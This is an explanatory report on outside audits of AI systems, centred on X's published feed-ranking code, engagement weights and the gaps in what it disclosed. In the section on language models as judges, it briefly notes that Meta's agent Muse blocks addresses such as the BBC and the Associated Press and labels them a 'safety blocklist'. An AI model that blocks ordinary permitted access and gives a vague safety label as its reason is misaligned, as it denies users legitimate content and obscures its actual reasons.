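# Does Disclosing Code and Data Let Outsiders Audit AI Systems?

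## What can a company disclose, and what does an outside audit need?

An outside audit of an AI system is a test run by people the company does not control, with findings that others can check and publish. The system may be a chatbot or the software that picks posts for a social media feed. Companies usually keep how these systems work private to protect trade secrets and users' data and to make the systems harder to game.

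Some companies have given outsiders partial access to their systems. Twitter, now X, published much of the code behind its main feed in 2023. Facebook has let selected academics study its data. Some AI developers publish models that anyone can download, and the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, let chosen evaluators test theirs. Each company can say that outsiders can now check its system, but whether they can depends on what the company disclosed and what the outsiders want to find out.

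Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare AI audits with the American car industry, where one federal agency enforces safety standards and another checks the fuel economy figures manufacturers report. They distinguish internal auditors, who work for the organisation being audited, external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. Regulators, journalists and non-profits can all be third-party auditors. A hired firm can also carry out an outside audit, but hardly under a contract that lets the company set the scope and withhold the result.

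### How a feed is built

A ranking system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders the posts a user sees. Twitter's is the best documented. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system assembles it in four steps. Twitter explained these steps in a 2023 engineering post, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) describe them from the company's code.

1. Gathering candidates. The system pulls about 1,500 posts from a pool of hundreds of millions. On average half come from accounts the user follows, and a model of how likely the user is to engage with each author helps to select them. To find posts by strangers, the system looks at what people with similar tastes have engaged with, and at which of some 145,000 communities the user and the post belong to.
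2. Scoring. A neural network of about 48 million parameters takes in thousands of facts about the user, the author and the post. For each candidate it estimates the probability of several actions, such as a like or a reply.
3. Filtering. The system drops posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that carry a safety flag. Some of this happens before scoring. X, in the description that accompanies its code, gives the purposes of its visibility filters as legal compliance, product quality, user trust and the protection of revenue.
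4. Mixing. The system blends the ranked posts with advertisements, suggestions of accounts to follow and other modules.

In 2023 this sequence ran about five billion times a day, so a fault affecting one feed in a million would occur about 5,000 times a day. But an outsider who collected a few thousand feeds would probably not see it.

### The scoring formula

The scoring step turns several probabilities into one number:

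score = sum of (engagement weight × predicted probability of each action)

An engagement weight is the number by which the system multiplies the predicted probability of one user action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probability, which is a forecast of what the user will do, from the weight, which is the company's judgment about how much that action should count.

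Suppose the network predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of writing a reply that the post's author then engages with, and a 0.05% chance of reporting the post. These probabilities are invented, and the chance of a repost is set to zero to keep the sum short. The engagement weights are Twitter's from 2023.

| Action | Engagement weight | Predicted probability | Contribution |
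|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 |
| Reply the author engages with | 75 | 0.001 | 0.075 |
| Report | −369 | 0.0005 | −0.1845 |

The score is 0.26 without the report term and about 0.076 with it, so a one-in-two-thousand chance of a report lowers the score by roughly 70%. A penalty as large as −369 makes sense because reports are rare. In this example a like is 200 times as probable as a report, so a penalty of ordinary size would barely affect the score.

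Twitter listed the engagement weights in a README, the text file that explains the code. Li and Gao give the same values for likes, reposts and replies, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the 75 and the −369. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, put a reply at 27 reposts, but the values above make it 13.5 reposts, or 27 likes. Messing may have mixed up the units, or the file may have changed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, noted that Twitter had already updated the file once since its release.

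### Seven things to disclose

"Transparency" can mean disclosing many different things. *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) sorts them into the broad categories of documentation, data, code and research. A finer division helps for audits, because a company can publish one of the items below and withhold another that the first depends on.

| Item | What it is | Its part in computing a score |
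|---|---|---|
| Code | The program's instructions | Needed: it contains the steps and names the inputs |
| Engagement weights | The multipliers in the formula | Needed |
| Model weights | The learned numbers inside the neural network | Needed: without them there are no probabilities to multiply |
| Training data | The past behaviour from which the network learned | Not needed, though it would let outsiders train a substitute |
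| Production configuration | The settings and switches with which the live system runs | Needed: it decides which models, filters and adjustments are on |
| Logs | Records of what the system showed, and to whom | Not needed; if they include scores, there is nothing left to compute |
| Access to staff | Conversations with the people who build and run the system | Not needed, but often the quickest way to learn what a setting is for |

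The worked example multiplied 13.5 by an assumed value of 0.01. Calculating that value for a real post and a real user requires the network with its model weights, and the thousands of facts the network takes in about that user and post at that moment. Many of those facts are personal data. Narayanan argued that Twitter could not release its trained models, or the data behind them, without violating users' privacy, and that outsiders therefore could not use the code to learn why a particular post reached a particular person.

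Companies adjust engagement weights often, so Twitter stored them outside the code and had to publish them separately, as Narayanan pointed out. Bekavac and Mayer found the same arrangement in the code X released in 2025, which has places for 30 engagement weights, all set to 0.0 by default. An outsider who ran the formula with those defaults would get a score of zero for every post.

The production configuration also affects the score after the sum. In the 2025 code, another setting multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow. Its default is 0.75, which would lower the example score from 0.076 to 0.057. The live system can override this default, and the code does not show whether it does.

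Nobody needs the training data to compute a score, but it may explain more than anything else on the list. Narayanan argues that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two models trained on different data with the same algorithm. Patterns in users' past behavior drive the recommendations. Narayanan offers this comparison as a rule of thumb, without testing it on Twitter's system, but if it holds, code is among the less revealing things a company can publish about a feed.

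### Five questions for an auditor

An auditor may want to know any of the following.

1. What mechanisms exist?
2. How strongly does each one act?
3. What effect does the system have on people?
4. Why does it behave as it does?
5. Is the disclosed system the one that runs?

Code is good evidence about a system's mechanisms. A reader can find a penalty for reports or a filter for old posts without running anything. Bekavac and Mayer concluded that X's code shows which mechanisms exist but not how strongly they act, because the values that determine their strength are set elsewhere. According to Li and Gao, the engagement weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply value from 13.5 to 5.0. With the same formula and all other values unchanged, that cut lowers the score in the example from about 0.076 to slightly below zero.

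Effects on people are even harder to establish. Narayanan warned against assuming that doubling a post's score doubles its audience. A score only ranks a post against its competitors, and whether users react to the post then affects later predictions, so its reach could change by more or less than its score. Measuring that change requires logs or experiments on the live system. Li and Gao had the published formula and some 40 million posts from X, but no record of which users had seen which post, so they had to simulate exposure.

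An auditor who asks "why" may want to know how the system produced a result or why the company designed it that way. The first question might be whether a post rose because of its predicted replies, its author's status, or a filter that removed its rivals. Tests that only look at outputs struggle to answer this. According to Bekavac and Mayer, they can establish that a feed leans one way but leave open where the lean comes from. The second question might be why someone at the company chose −369. Cen and Alur acknowledge that testing a system's outputs cannot reveal its developers' intentions. The reason might be in a design document or an engineer's memory, but is unlikely to be in the arithmetic itself.

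Without an answer to the last question, the answers to the other four are less reliable. A company could publish its code in good faith and replace the live version a week later. Messing saw nothing in Twitter's 2023 release to suggest that the code was not authentic, but that doesn't prove it was. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders cannot confirm that disclosed code is the code that runs.

Before an audit can produce a finding, someone has to turn its question into a claim that evidence could contradict. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, the statistician's procedure for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to reject a starting assumption. The starting assumption works like a legal presumption, so whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. Suppose a company states that paying users get no extra reach. An auditor could presume the statement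 true, compare the reach of matched paying and non-paying accounts, and reject the statement only if the gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce. The threshold for rejection sets how often the auditor will wrongly accuse an honest company. This test requires many observations but no code, though observations would probably not be enough to identify which component favoured the paying accounts.

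### Kinds of access

Black-box access means being able only to give a system inputs and see its outputs. Anyone who types a question into a chatbot has it. Black-box access to a feed is more awkward to use, because the input is a whole account, including its follows and clicks, and the output is only the list of selected posts, not the candidates that were rejected. Cen and Alur still treat black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have. Their strongest reason, which bears on the fifth question, is that what an auditor observes this way definitely comes from the system itself, whereas a document or a code file may describe something else. Black-box access also doesn't expose the company's trade secrets, and the same test still works after the company rebuilds the system.

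White-box access lets an auditor inspect and experiment on the inside of a system, including its model weights. For Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), this includes reading the network's internal activity as it handles an input, and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, to see what changes. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, they argue that rigorous audits need more than queries. They also describe intermediate "grey-box" access, in which the auditor sees some internal quantities, such as the probabilities behind a chatbot's choice of words.

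"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" classifies source code as "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation, training data and deployment details, and treats white-box access as a separate category. This distinction fits Twitter's 2023 release well, because readers could study the program around the neural network but could not inspect or query the network itself.

Privileged access is access to non-public data, models or staff that chosen outsiders receive on stated terms. The term does not specify how much they can see. Evaluators who may only send queries to an unreleased model have privileged access that is also black-box. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, gives people white-box access without special permission. The terms of privileged access need as much attention as the findings because they can determine which questions the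 outsiders may pursue and what they may publish. Casper and colleagues want audit reports to state what access the auditors had and what methods they used. Finding no problems is much weaker evidence if the auditor could only send queries than if they could inspect the model's internals.

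## What did X publish, and what did readers learn from it?

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of the program behind its "For You" feed in two repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Twitter said in its announcement that it had left out the training data, the model weights, the code that recommends advertisements, and anything that could endanger users or help people manipulate the platform. Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that most of the code for training the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts was also missing.

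*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) records two promises that Elon Musk, who had bought the company in late 2022, made that day. He promised that any interested person could now "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". No one could do this from the release without the model weights, the production configuration and users' data. He also promised that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and that substantial improvements would appear in the public repository.

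### Two updates in two and a half years

X made its first substantive update to the repository in July 2023 and its second 26 months later, in September 2025. The July version included a small multiplier for authors who could sell subscriptions to their posts. In December 2024, between the two updates, Musk announced a major overhaul of the live system, with ten times as many parameters in one part of the model. Anyone who studied the public code in early 2025 was therefore reading an outdated version of the system.

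X released the September 2025 update as a single batch of about 65,000 new lines. It connected the feed to Grok, the language model made by Musk's AI company xAI. Grok could label a post as spam, gore or low quality, and other parts of the program could then filter posts by label. By then, the repository also covered the notifications that recommend posts. X still did not provide the top-level build file that a programmer would need to assemble the parts into a working program.

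### A new repository and a four-week schedule

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish, within seven days, all the code that selects ordinary posts and advertisements. He also promised to repeat this every four weeks, with notes explaining what had changed. X announced the release on 20 January, according to PPC Land (2026). The code was in a new repository and described a rebuilt ranking system.

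The new system's core is Phoenix, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from xAI's Grok-1 model. Phoenix takes in a record of what a user has liked, replied to and shared. For each candidate post, it predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking or reporting it. As before, the system uses engagement weights to combine the predictions. In its documentation, X (2026) states that it removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules.

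X published this formula without the engagement weights, which it said it had excluded "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Readers knew less about the live system's weights in January 2026 than they had in April 2023.

Under X's four-week schedule, updates were due in February, March, April and early May, but BeInCrypto's *X Algorithm Repo Sits at One Commit 4 Months After Open-Source Promise* reported that the repository still held only the original upload in May. Musk renewed the promise, this time for monthly updates.

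On 15 May X released the first version that outsiders could run from start to finish. It included a small trained version of Phoenix, with two layers, in an archive of about three gigabytes. X also added code for placing advertisements and for classifying posts by topic or as spam, but the release still did not include the engagement weights.

TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to open X's entire codebase after a security review, and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matched the published code.

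### The August 2026 expansion

X's 13 August release was much larger than its earlier ones but did not include the whole codebase. The repository grew to 10 to 15 times its previous size, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people could see the systems that filter out rule-breaking content and run some components, such as the ranker, outside the company.

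*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report, gives the fullest list of what X published. X released the engagement weights, the visibility filters, the systems that score spam and abuse, and the code that trains and serves Phoenix. It also supplied synthetic data and smaller configurations for experiments. Outsiders can use these to see how the system works, but not to predict a real person's feed.

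X also began testing a tool that shows users whether the platform has quietly limited the reach of their posts, or "shadowbanned" them (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool*). Users in the test can download a summary of the labels that X applied to their account and posts over the past month. The summary covers only the user's own account, but it records what the live system did, which published code cannot show.

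Updates have been frequent since then. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, posted *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* in early December 2026. The post tracks one engagement weight through four changes since August. The latest release changed 211 files. X therefore broke its schedule in the first half of the year but has roughly kept to it since August.

### First reactions

Messing called the 2023 release "highly redacted" and was sceptical that it advanced transparency. Messing argued that even if outsiders had the missing model and data, they would probably need to test the live system, because it behaves differently for every user. Twitter had just made such testing harder by raising the price of its API to about $500,000 a year. Researchers use the API to collect posts in bulk, and they needed that data to check what the released code did.

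Researchers whom Engadget interviewed about the January 2026 release also criticized it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said such releases create a "pretense" of transparency, because people assume they can use the code for auditing or oversight when they cannot. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, could not reproduce the ranking system because the model was missing. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University most wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased regardless of the surrounding code.

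The May and August releases addressed part of Lazzaroni's complaint, because readers can now run a small model and see the engagement weights. They did little to address Foroughifar's complaint, because synthetic data don't show how X's users behave.

Thickstun also argued that more of the decision-making now happens inside neural networks that even X's engineers do not fully understand. Lazzaroni made a similar point but wrongly said that the older system computed scores from actual counts of likes and replies. The 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities. The older network based those predictions partly on thousands of facts that engineers had chosen, while Phoenix learns from a user's raw history.

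### What the formula taught

Narayanan considered the scoring formula, with its engagement weights, the most important disclosure of 2023. Because Twitter kept the weights outside the code, it could have published them without releasing any code. In September 2025 and January 2026, X released a great deal of code but no weights. Narayanan recommended that platforms treat this kind of information, meaning the signals a system uses and how it defines engagement, as an essential disclosure in its own right.

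The table compares some of the 2023 values that Landian News lists with those Antipov reports for August 2026. A dash means the action had no separate value.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Copy the link to share it | – | 20 |
| Negative feedback in general | −74 | – |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 |
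| Block the author | – | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | – | −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Only the ratios within a column mean much, because a different network made the predictions in each period. A reply was worth 27 likes in 2023 and 10 in August 2026. Readers can easily miss this. Mick, for example, logged the rise in the "not interested" penalty from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in December as a harsher penalty. But the value of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes fell from about 86 to about 79.

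The formula also showed readers what the company had chosen not to reward. In 2023, Narayanan observed that Twitter did not appear to use predictions of "dwell", the time a user spends paused on a post. He approved of this because people pause on trashy content they would never share. By May 2026, the actions Phoenix predicted included dwell.

Readers also learned about penalties outside the formula. Messing found that the 2023 code appeared to remove links to competitors' sites, perhaps only from posts by accounts the user did not follow. The August 2026 code cuts the score of each further post by the same author, to as little as a quarter of its original value, so that one account cannot fill the feed. It also drops posts older than 48 hours. Some safety labels leave a post visible to the author's followers but keep it out of recommendations to strangers, which would explain why an author's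 regular audience may keep responding while new readers disappear. These rules are set by hand, and there are many of them, even though the system's documentation says that the transformer does "all the heavy lifting".

### The boost for paying subscribers

The clearest finding from the 2023 code was that it boosted subscribers to Twitter Blue, the paid service that came with a blue checkmark. By default, the code multiplied a subscriber's score by 4 for viewers who followed the subscriber and by 2 for those who did not, though the live system could override these values. Posts usually reached a stranger only if someone in the stranger's network had liked the post or followed its author, but Bekavac and Mayer also found a rule that exempted subscribers' posts from this condition.

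The code showed that Twitter boosted subscribers' ordinary posts. According to Narayanan, Twitter's page for subscribers advertised priority for their replies but did not mention this boost. Messing, citing the researcher Jonathan Stray, wrote that the US Federal Trade Commission might require Twitter to label the posts as advertisements if the boost counts as paid promotion.

Narayanan warned that multiplying a post's score is not the same as multiplying its reach. Suppose, using invented scores, that a subscriber's post scores 0.05 and a viewer scrolls through 50 posts. Multiplying by 4 raises the post's score to 0.20. If the fiftieth post in the viewer's feed scores 0.30, the viewer still never sees the subscriber's post. If the fiftieth scores 0.06, the multiplier moves the post well inside the part of the feed that the viewer sees. The gain in reach could therefore be smaller or larger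 than fourfold. Narayanan thought that only Twitter could know the actual gain, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

By September 2025, the code that runs no longer contained the explicit multipliers for verified authors. An author's verification status was still an input to the ranking network, but Bekavac and Mayer could not determine its effect. The advantage that anyone could read as a number in 2023 may have ended, or it may remain inside a model that nobody outside X can inspect. The European Commission's December 2025 fine on X partly concerned the checkmark's design but did not address ranking.

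### The labels for Musk, Democrats and Republicans

Readers of the 2023 code quickly found labels named "author_is_elon", "author_is_democrat" and "author_is_republican", and one for "power users". Many took them as proof of favouritism. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* quotes someone who described them as explicit terms that the system "special cased".

The evidence indicates that Twitter used the labels to count posts, not to rank them. Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation*, quotes comments in the code that describe the labels as "used purely for metrics collection", to make sure that changes did not harm one group more than others. Comments can be false, but Messing read the code and came to the same conclusion. The labels fed statistics to Twitter's experimentation platform, which compared versions of its product.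 Twitter deleted the code a day later, and its description of the change also mentioned measuring how often the system served posts from particular groups. Musk claimed he had not known about the labels and said that dividing people into Republicans and Democrats made no sense.

The labels could still have shaped the feed without entering a score. Twitter had historically used the experimentation platform to decide which changes to launch, so engineers might have dropped a new spam filter if they saw that it reduced Musk's audience, or one party's. Messing thought the party statistics could have affected which safety features went live. Messing also mentioned press reports that Twitter may have given Musk's posts a special boost, and noted that anyone running such a boost would want these measurements. The labels are consistent with a boost but do not establish that there was one.

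The misreading persisted into January 2026, when Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research wrote, in an expert opinion published in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, that earlier versions "directly revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts". The code showed only that Twitter was measuring Musk's posts. Wiedemann argues more convincingly that a model that learns from engagement can favour angry or extreme posts without any programmer writing a rule to do so. A reader who searches the code for bias may therefore miss it.

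Other errors came from reading real code out of context. In 2023 a widely shared list said that likes boosted a post 30-fold, reposts 20-fold and replies not at all, and Social Media Today (2023) reported it as the missing ranking information. Messing traced those numbers to a search tool that helps retrieve candidate posts. The scoring formula ranked the three in the opposite order, with replies weighted far more than likes. Messing also rejected reports that Twitter was suppressing posts about Ukraine, because the code in question belonged to Spaces, its live audio product.

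Messing equated a reply with 27 reposts, but the README's values make it equal to 27 likes. This was probably a mix-up of units, since Messing correctly gave a like as half a repost. Engadget repeated the 27-repost figure nearly three years later.

### Does publication help people game the feed?

Companies give three reasons for withholding parts of a ranking system, and they do not apply equally to every part. Privacy, the strongest, is a reason to withhold the training data and the models learned from it, but not the engagement weights, which contain no information about any user.

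Security is a better argument for keeping the filters secret. Messing worried in 2023 that label names such as "HighCryptospamScore" might give scammers hints about how to avoid detection. A similar worry is that ordinary users could game the formula by shaping their posts to suit it. Narayanan did not accept gaming as a reason for secrecy in principle, since platforms can detect it and make their ranking more resistant to it.

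In August 2026, X published the engagement weights that it had withheld in January for security reasons, along with many of the filters. Either the risk was smaller than X had said, or the company decided to accept it.

People tried to use the information. On the day of the release, Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told readers that a shared link was worth 40 likes and that one report could destroy a post. Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, explained to musicians how video, reply loops and link penalties would affect their promotion. Similar advice had already spread in January, when the values were still secret and people trying to game the feed had to guess. Engadget found one such post with more than 350,000 views, and Thickstun said that its kind of conclusion could not follow from what X had released.

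The August advice about reports was also wrong, because the formula uses the predicted probability of a report, not the number of reports. X added a note the next day to correct this. On average, the probability of a report is less than a thousandth of the probability of a like. With values of −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, the average report term therefore cancels less than half of the average like term. X also says that a report affects ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed, which would weaken a reporting campaign organised in a group chat. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested that safeguard.

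X's response is the best sign that users gamed the published formula, though it is weak evidence. According to Mick, on 19 November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says in its description that a labelled post gets no credit for the predicted action. The code also names a check for "copy link bait", and copying a link had the largest positive value in the August list. This is consistent with users reading the formula, starting to beg for copied links and forcing X to react. But people begged for engagement long before X published anything, and no one has measured whether they did so more after August.

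If the story is right, it supports Narayanan's view, because X responded with countermeasures and published them too, though not in full. Mick could not confirm that the new penalties were in force, because the public code omits the final switch that controls them.

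## How far does a systematic reading of the code get?

Most early readers of X's code opened the files that looked interesting, which produced some real findings and several false ones. Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, developed a repeatable procedure and applied it to the code X released in September 2025. Hardly anyone had tried this before. In a 2025 review they cite, only one of 176 algorithm audits had read source code, and it examined news apps, not a ranking system.

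### Walking backwards from the feed

X's repository contained about 615,000 lines, spread over dozens of services. Reading all of it would take too long and would still miss the many settings that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore began with X's public statements and listed the parts that X described as live or recently changed, such as Grok and paid verification. They used these statements only to decide where to look, and based every claim about the system on one archived version of the code, so other people can check the same lines. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references across files, then verified each claim themselves.

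They started from the program that assembles the finished feed and worked backwards. If the feed uses a label, for example, some component must attach it, and another must produce it. They followed each trail until it ended inside the repository or left it. They also checked whether the code was reachable, meaning that the pipeline that serves the feed calls it, and set aside any that wasn't. Where reachable code depended on a model, list, service or setting that X had not published, they recorded a dead end. Finally, they sorted the components into four classes.

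| Class | What X published | What a reader can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | How the component behaves | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, without the live values | What the component does, but not how strongly | The discount on posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
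| Interface only | The call to an outside service or model | That a decision happens, and what comes back | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts |
| Opaque | A name | That something exists | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

Readers may be unable to compute a real result even when they can inspect all of a component's code. X's reputation formula is 130 + 5.21 × ln(r), rounded, where r measures how well connected an account is in the follower network. An account with an r of one in a million would score 58, before a penalty for accounts that follow far more people than follow them. But X did not publish the network data used to calculate r, so outsiders cannot work out any real account's score.

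### One reply on its way to a feed

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes by tracing how the system scores a paying subscriber's reply for a viewer who does not follow that subscriber.

1. Finding the reply. One service merges about 35 sources of posts by strangers. Settings outside the code decide which sources run and how many posts each supplies, and several sources query indexes that X did not publish. A reader can list the sources but cannot tell which of them would find this reply.
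2. First filters. The system drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate, or something the viewer has already seen. X wrote these rules into the code along with their values, so a reader knows exactly what they do.
3. Attaching information. Outside services supply the author's subscriber status, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if Grok is switched on, Grok's labels. A reader can see which facts arrive, and that the interest score exists only for posts with at least nine likes, but not how the services produce them.
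4. Scoring. A model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement, with the author's subscriber status among its inputs. The system combines these predictions into a score and multiplies it by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original score. The model is out of reach, and the live system may use other values for the engagement weights and both discounts.
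5. Second filters. Four filters can remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. All four are off by default, and the code does not reveal whether X has turned them on.
6. Mixing. The system combines the ranked posts with about twenty other modules, such as advertisements, at positions fixed in the code. One module, a video carousel, draws on a product whose code is missing altogether.

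With the default discounts, the reply would need a base score about 78% higher than that of an original post by a followed account to end up with the same final score. Subscriber status might make up some of that difference, but the code does not show whether it does.

### Dead-ends and dead code

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends. They class three as parameter-dependent, six as interface only and four as opaque. Most concern the ranking models, Grok's labels, or lists that X maintains outside the published code.

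The code sets all 30 engagement weights to 0.0. X published the range that each may take, but 22 of them can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so a reader cannot tell whether X rewards or punishes the actions they apply to. The code also contains an option, off by default, that adjusts the weights by a random amount that varies by user and by day. With that option on, even a complete list of the live values would not give the exact weights used for one person's feed.

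Bekavac and Mayer accept that trade secrets and security explain some of the gaps. But outsiders cannot judge whether those reasons justify any particular omission, because they cannot see what X left out.

The reachability check guarded against a different error. When X rebuilt the feed in 2025, it left three older pipelines in the repository, and their files refer to 36 settings that the release does not define. These look just like dead-ends, but the new feed never calls the old pipelines, and all 36 settings appear with their default values in the July 2023 version. One of them exempted verified authors from a condition for reaching strangers. Others controlled filters against "competitor" accounts and links, like the one Messing had noticed in 2023. Without the check, a reader could have accused X of still favouring subscribers or suppressing rivals in these ways, based on code that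 the new feed does not use. Bekavac and Mayer say that they would have reported such findings themselves without it.

Even this check follows only the connections in the published code, and the live system may have different ones.

### Mechanisms they could name but not measure

The audit's most interesting findings concern political labels, paid verification and "evergreen" content. Bekavac and Mayer could describe each mechanism but not establish its effect.

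When switched on, Grok attaches 13 annotations to each post, including one for political inclination, with values such as left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for metrics and does not affect recommendations. The rest of the code confirms this, since no filter, multiplier or model input uses the label. However, the system counts how many left, right and neutral posts it serves to each viewer and can log the counts with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default. If X turned it on, it would have a record of the political leanings of the posts served to each person, and the code does not show whether advertising or model training would use that record. EU law restricts the processing of data about political opinions and bans advertising based on profiles that use such data. The counter resembles the Democrat and Republican labels that Twitter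 deleted in 2023, except that those labels classified authors and the counter relies on labels for posts.

The 2025 code no longer has the explicit multipliers for paid verification found in the 2023 code, but payment may still affect ranking in ways other than the ranking model's use of subscriber status. X's notification code still calls an older recommendation service that places subscribers' posts first by default. The system that sets the ranking parameters also receives the viewer's subscription status, so paying viewers may get a differently ranked feed. The code reserves a category for "promoted creator" posts, although the channel that would supply them is not connected. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues that X must label posts as advertisements if a subscription boosts them. The 2025 code gives that argument little support, because it shows that payment is connected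 to ranking but not that paying boosts a post.

X selects some posts, which it calls "evergreen", for additional routes into the pool of candidates, one of which crosses national borders. These posts still have to meet the 48-hour limit in the main pipeline. An internal table lists them, but the repository contains neither the selection criteria nor the program that fills the table. The additional routes are all off by default, and one runs only as a test whose results the system discards. If X has turned the others on, it operates a curated channel that users cannot see.

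### When a language model does the judging

In 2023 Twitter published the training code for its abuse classifier. Readers could see the model's architecture and the eight categories it sorted posts into, but not its weights. By 2025 Grok could do part of this work, and the published code only received its results. X did not define "spam", "low quality" or "slop" anywhere in the release, and names alone are a poor guide to what a category covers. Bekavac and Mayer mention Meta's AI agent Muse, which is given the explanation "safety blocklist" for blocked addresses that include the BBC and the Associated Press.

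The immediate loss to readers was fairly small. Bekavac and Mayer also class the old abuse classifier as interface only, because Twitter had withheld its model weights, its training data and the names of some inputs. The change matters more to an auditor with better access. With the old classifier's model weights, an auditor could run it on the same post twice, get the same result, and study what separates the posts it flags from those it doesn't. Grok's prompts and model weights would let the auditor read the instructions, but Grok might label the same post spam on one run and not on the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

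X's system asks Grok about each post once and stores the answer as a label. Each decision rests on that stored label, which a rerun may not reproduce, so an auditor would need the labels as well as the prompts. With the prompts and the model, an auditor could also run a thousand posts ten times each to estimate how often a label flips and whether it flips more for some kinds of speaker. Bekavac and Mayer had neither the prompts nor the model, so the stability of Grok's labels is unknown.

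### What the August 2026 release closed

The audit covers only the September 2025 code. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the new repository that X opened in January 2026, because their work had already begun and X's help pages still referred to the old one. The 13 dead-ends they found are still a useful checklist for the newer code, although X has replaced so much of the system that they correspond to it only loosely.

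The new repository had similar gaps in May 2026. Roberg reported in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* that the code referred to more than sixty parameters, including the engagement weights, in a module that X had left out. X had said the release contained a runnable pipeline, but that claim apparently applied only to the demonstration model and not to the services around it.

The August release filled many of these gaps.

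| Missing in September 2025 | After August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Values of the engagement weights | Closed, for the new formula |
| Switches for Grok, Phoenix and other parts | Partly closed: many defaults are public |
| Phoenix ranking model | Partly closed: code and a small trained version are public, the live model weights are not |
| Interest-similarity services | Partly closed: X added code for its interest clusters |
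| How Grok produces its labels | Partly closed: code is public, prompts are not |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | Partly closed: the safety labels have public names |
| Navi ranking model | Open, but Phoenix has taken its place |
| Grok's topic numbers | No sign of release |
| Settings and data for the reputation score | No sign of release |
| Source of the evergreen table | No sign of release |
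| Contents of the evergreen video index | No sign of release |
| Source of the gold, grey and legacy badges | No sign of release |
| Video product behind the carousel | No sign of release |

In this comparison, X closed one dead end, partly closed five and left seven open. The last six verdicts are provisional because X may have dropped some of the components they concern along with the old system.

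The one it closed was important. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading, counts about sixty engagement weights and gives the main values. It also reports that when two people follow each other, the engagement weight for a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20, a boost nobody could have measured from the 2025 code. The discounts look different too. JOPR describes a single multiplier of 0.75 for both strangers' posts and replies from followed accounts. If that is right, the subscriber's reply would now keep 75% of its score, not 56%.

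These values are still somewhat uncertain. Antipov notes that some settings for promoting new authors depend on the user's experiment group. Readers can also disagree about rules that are visible in the code. Antipov reports a 48-hour age limit for posts, while JOPR finds that age limits vary with a post's source and that a universal cutoff is too broad a description.

X's published code shows which replies its coordinated-spam detector exempts and when X overrules the language model it uses, but not what makes the model flag a post. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* traces how the detector works and quotes a comment in the code saying that X excluded the prompts "to reduce gameability". The detector ignores replies in threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies written by accounts with a high reputation or with the grey badge that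 X gives to governments and multilateral organisations. After the language model answers, three hand-written checks can discard its finding, one of which requires it to have flagged at least two posts.

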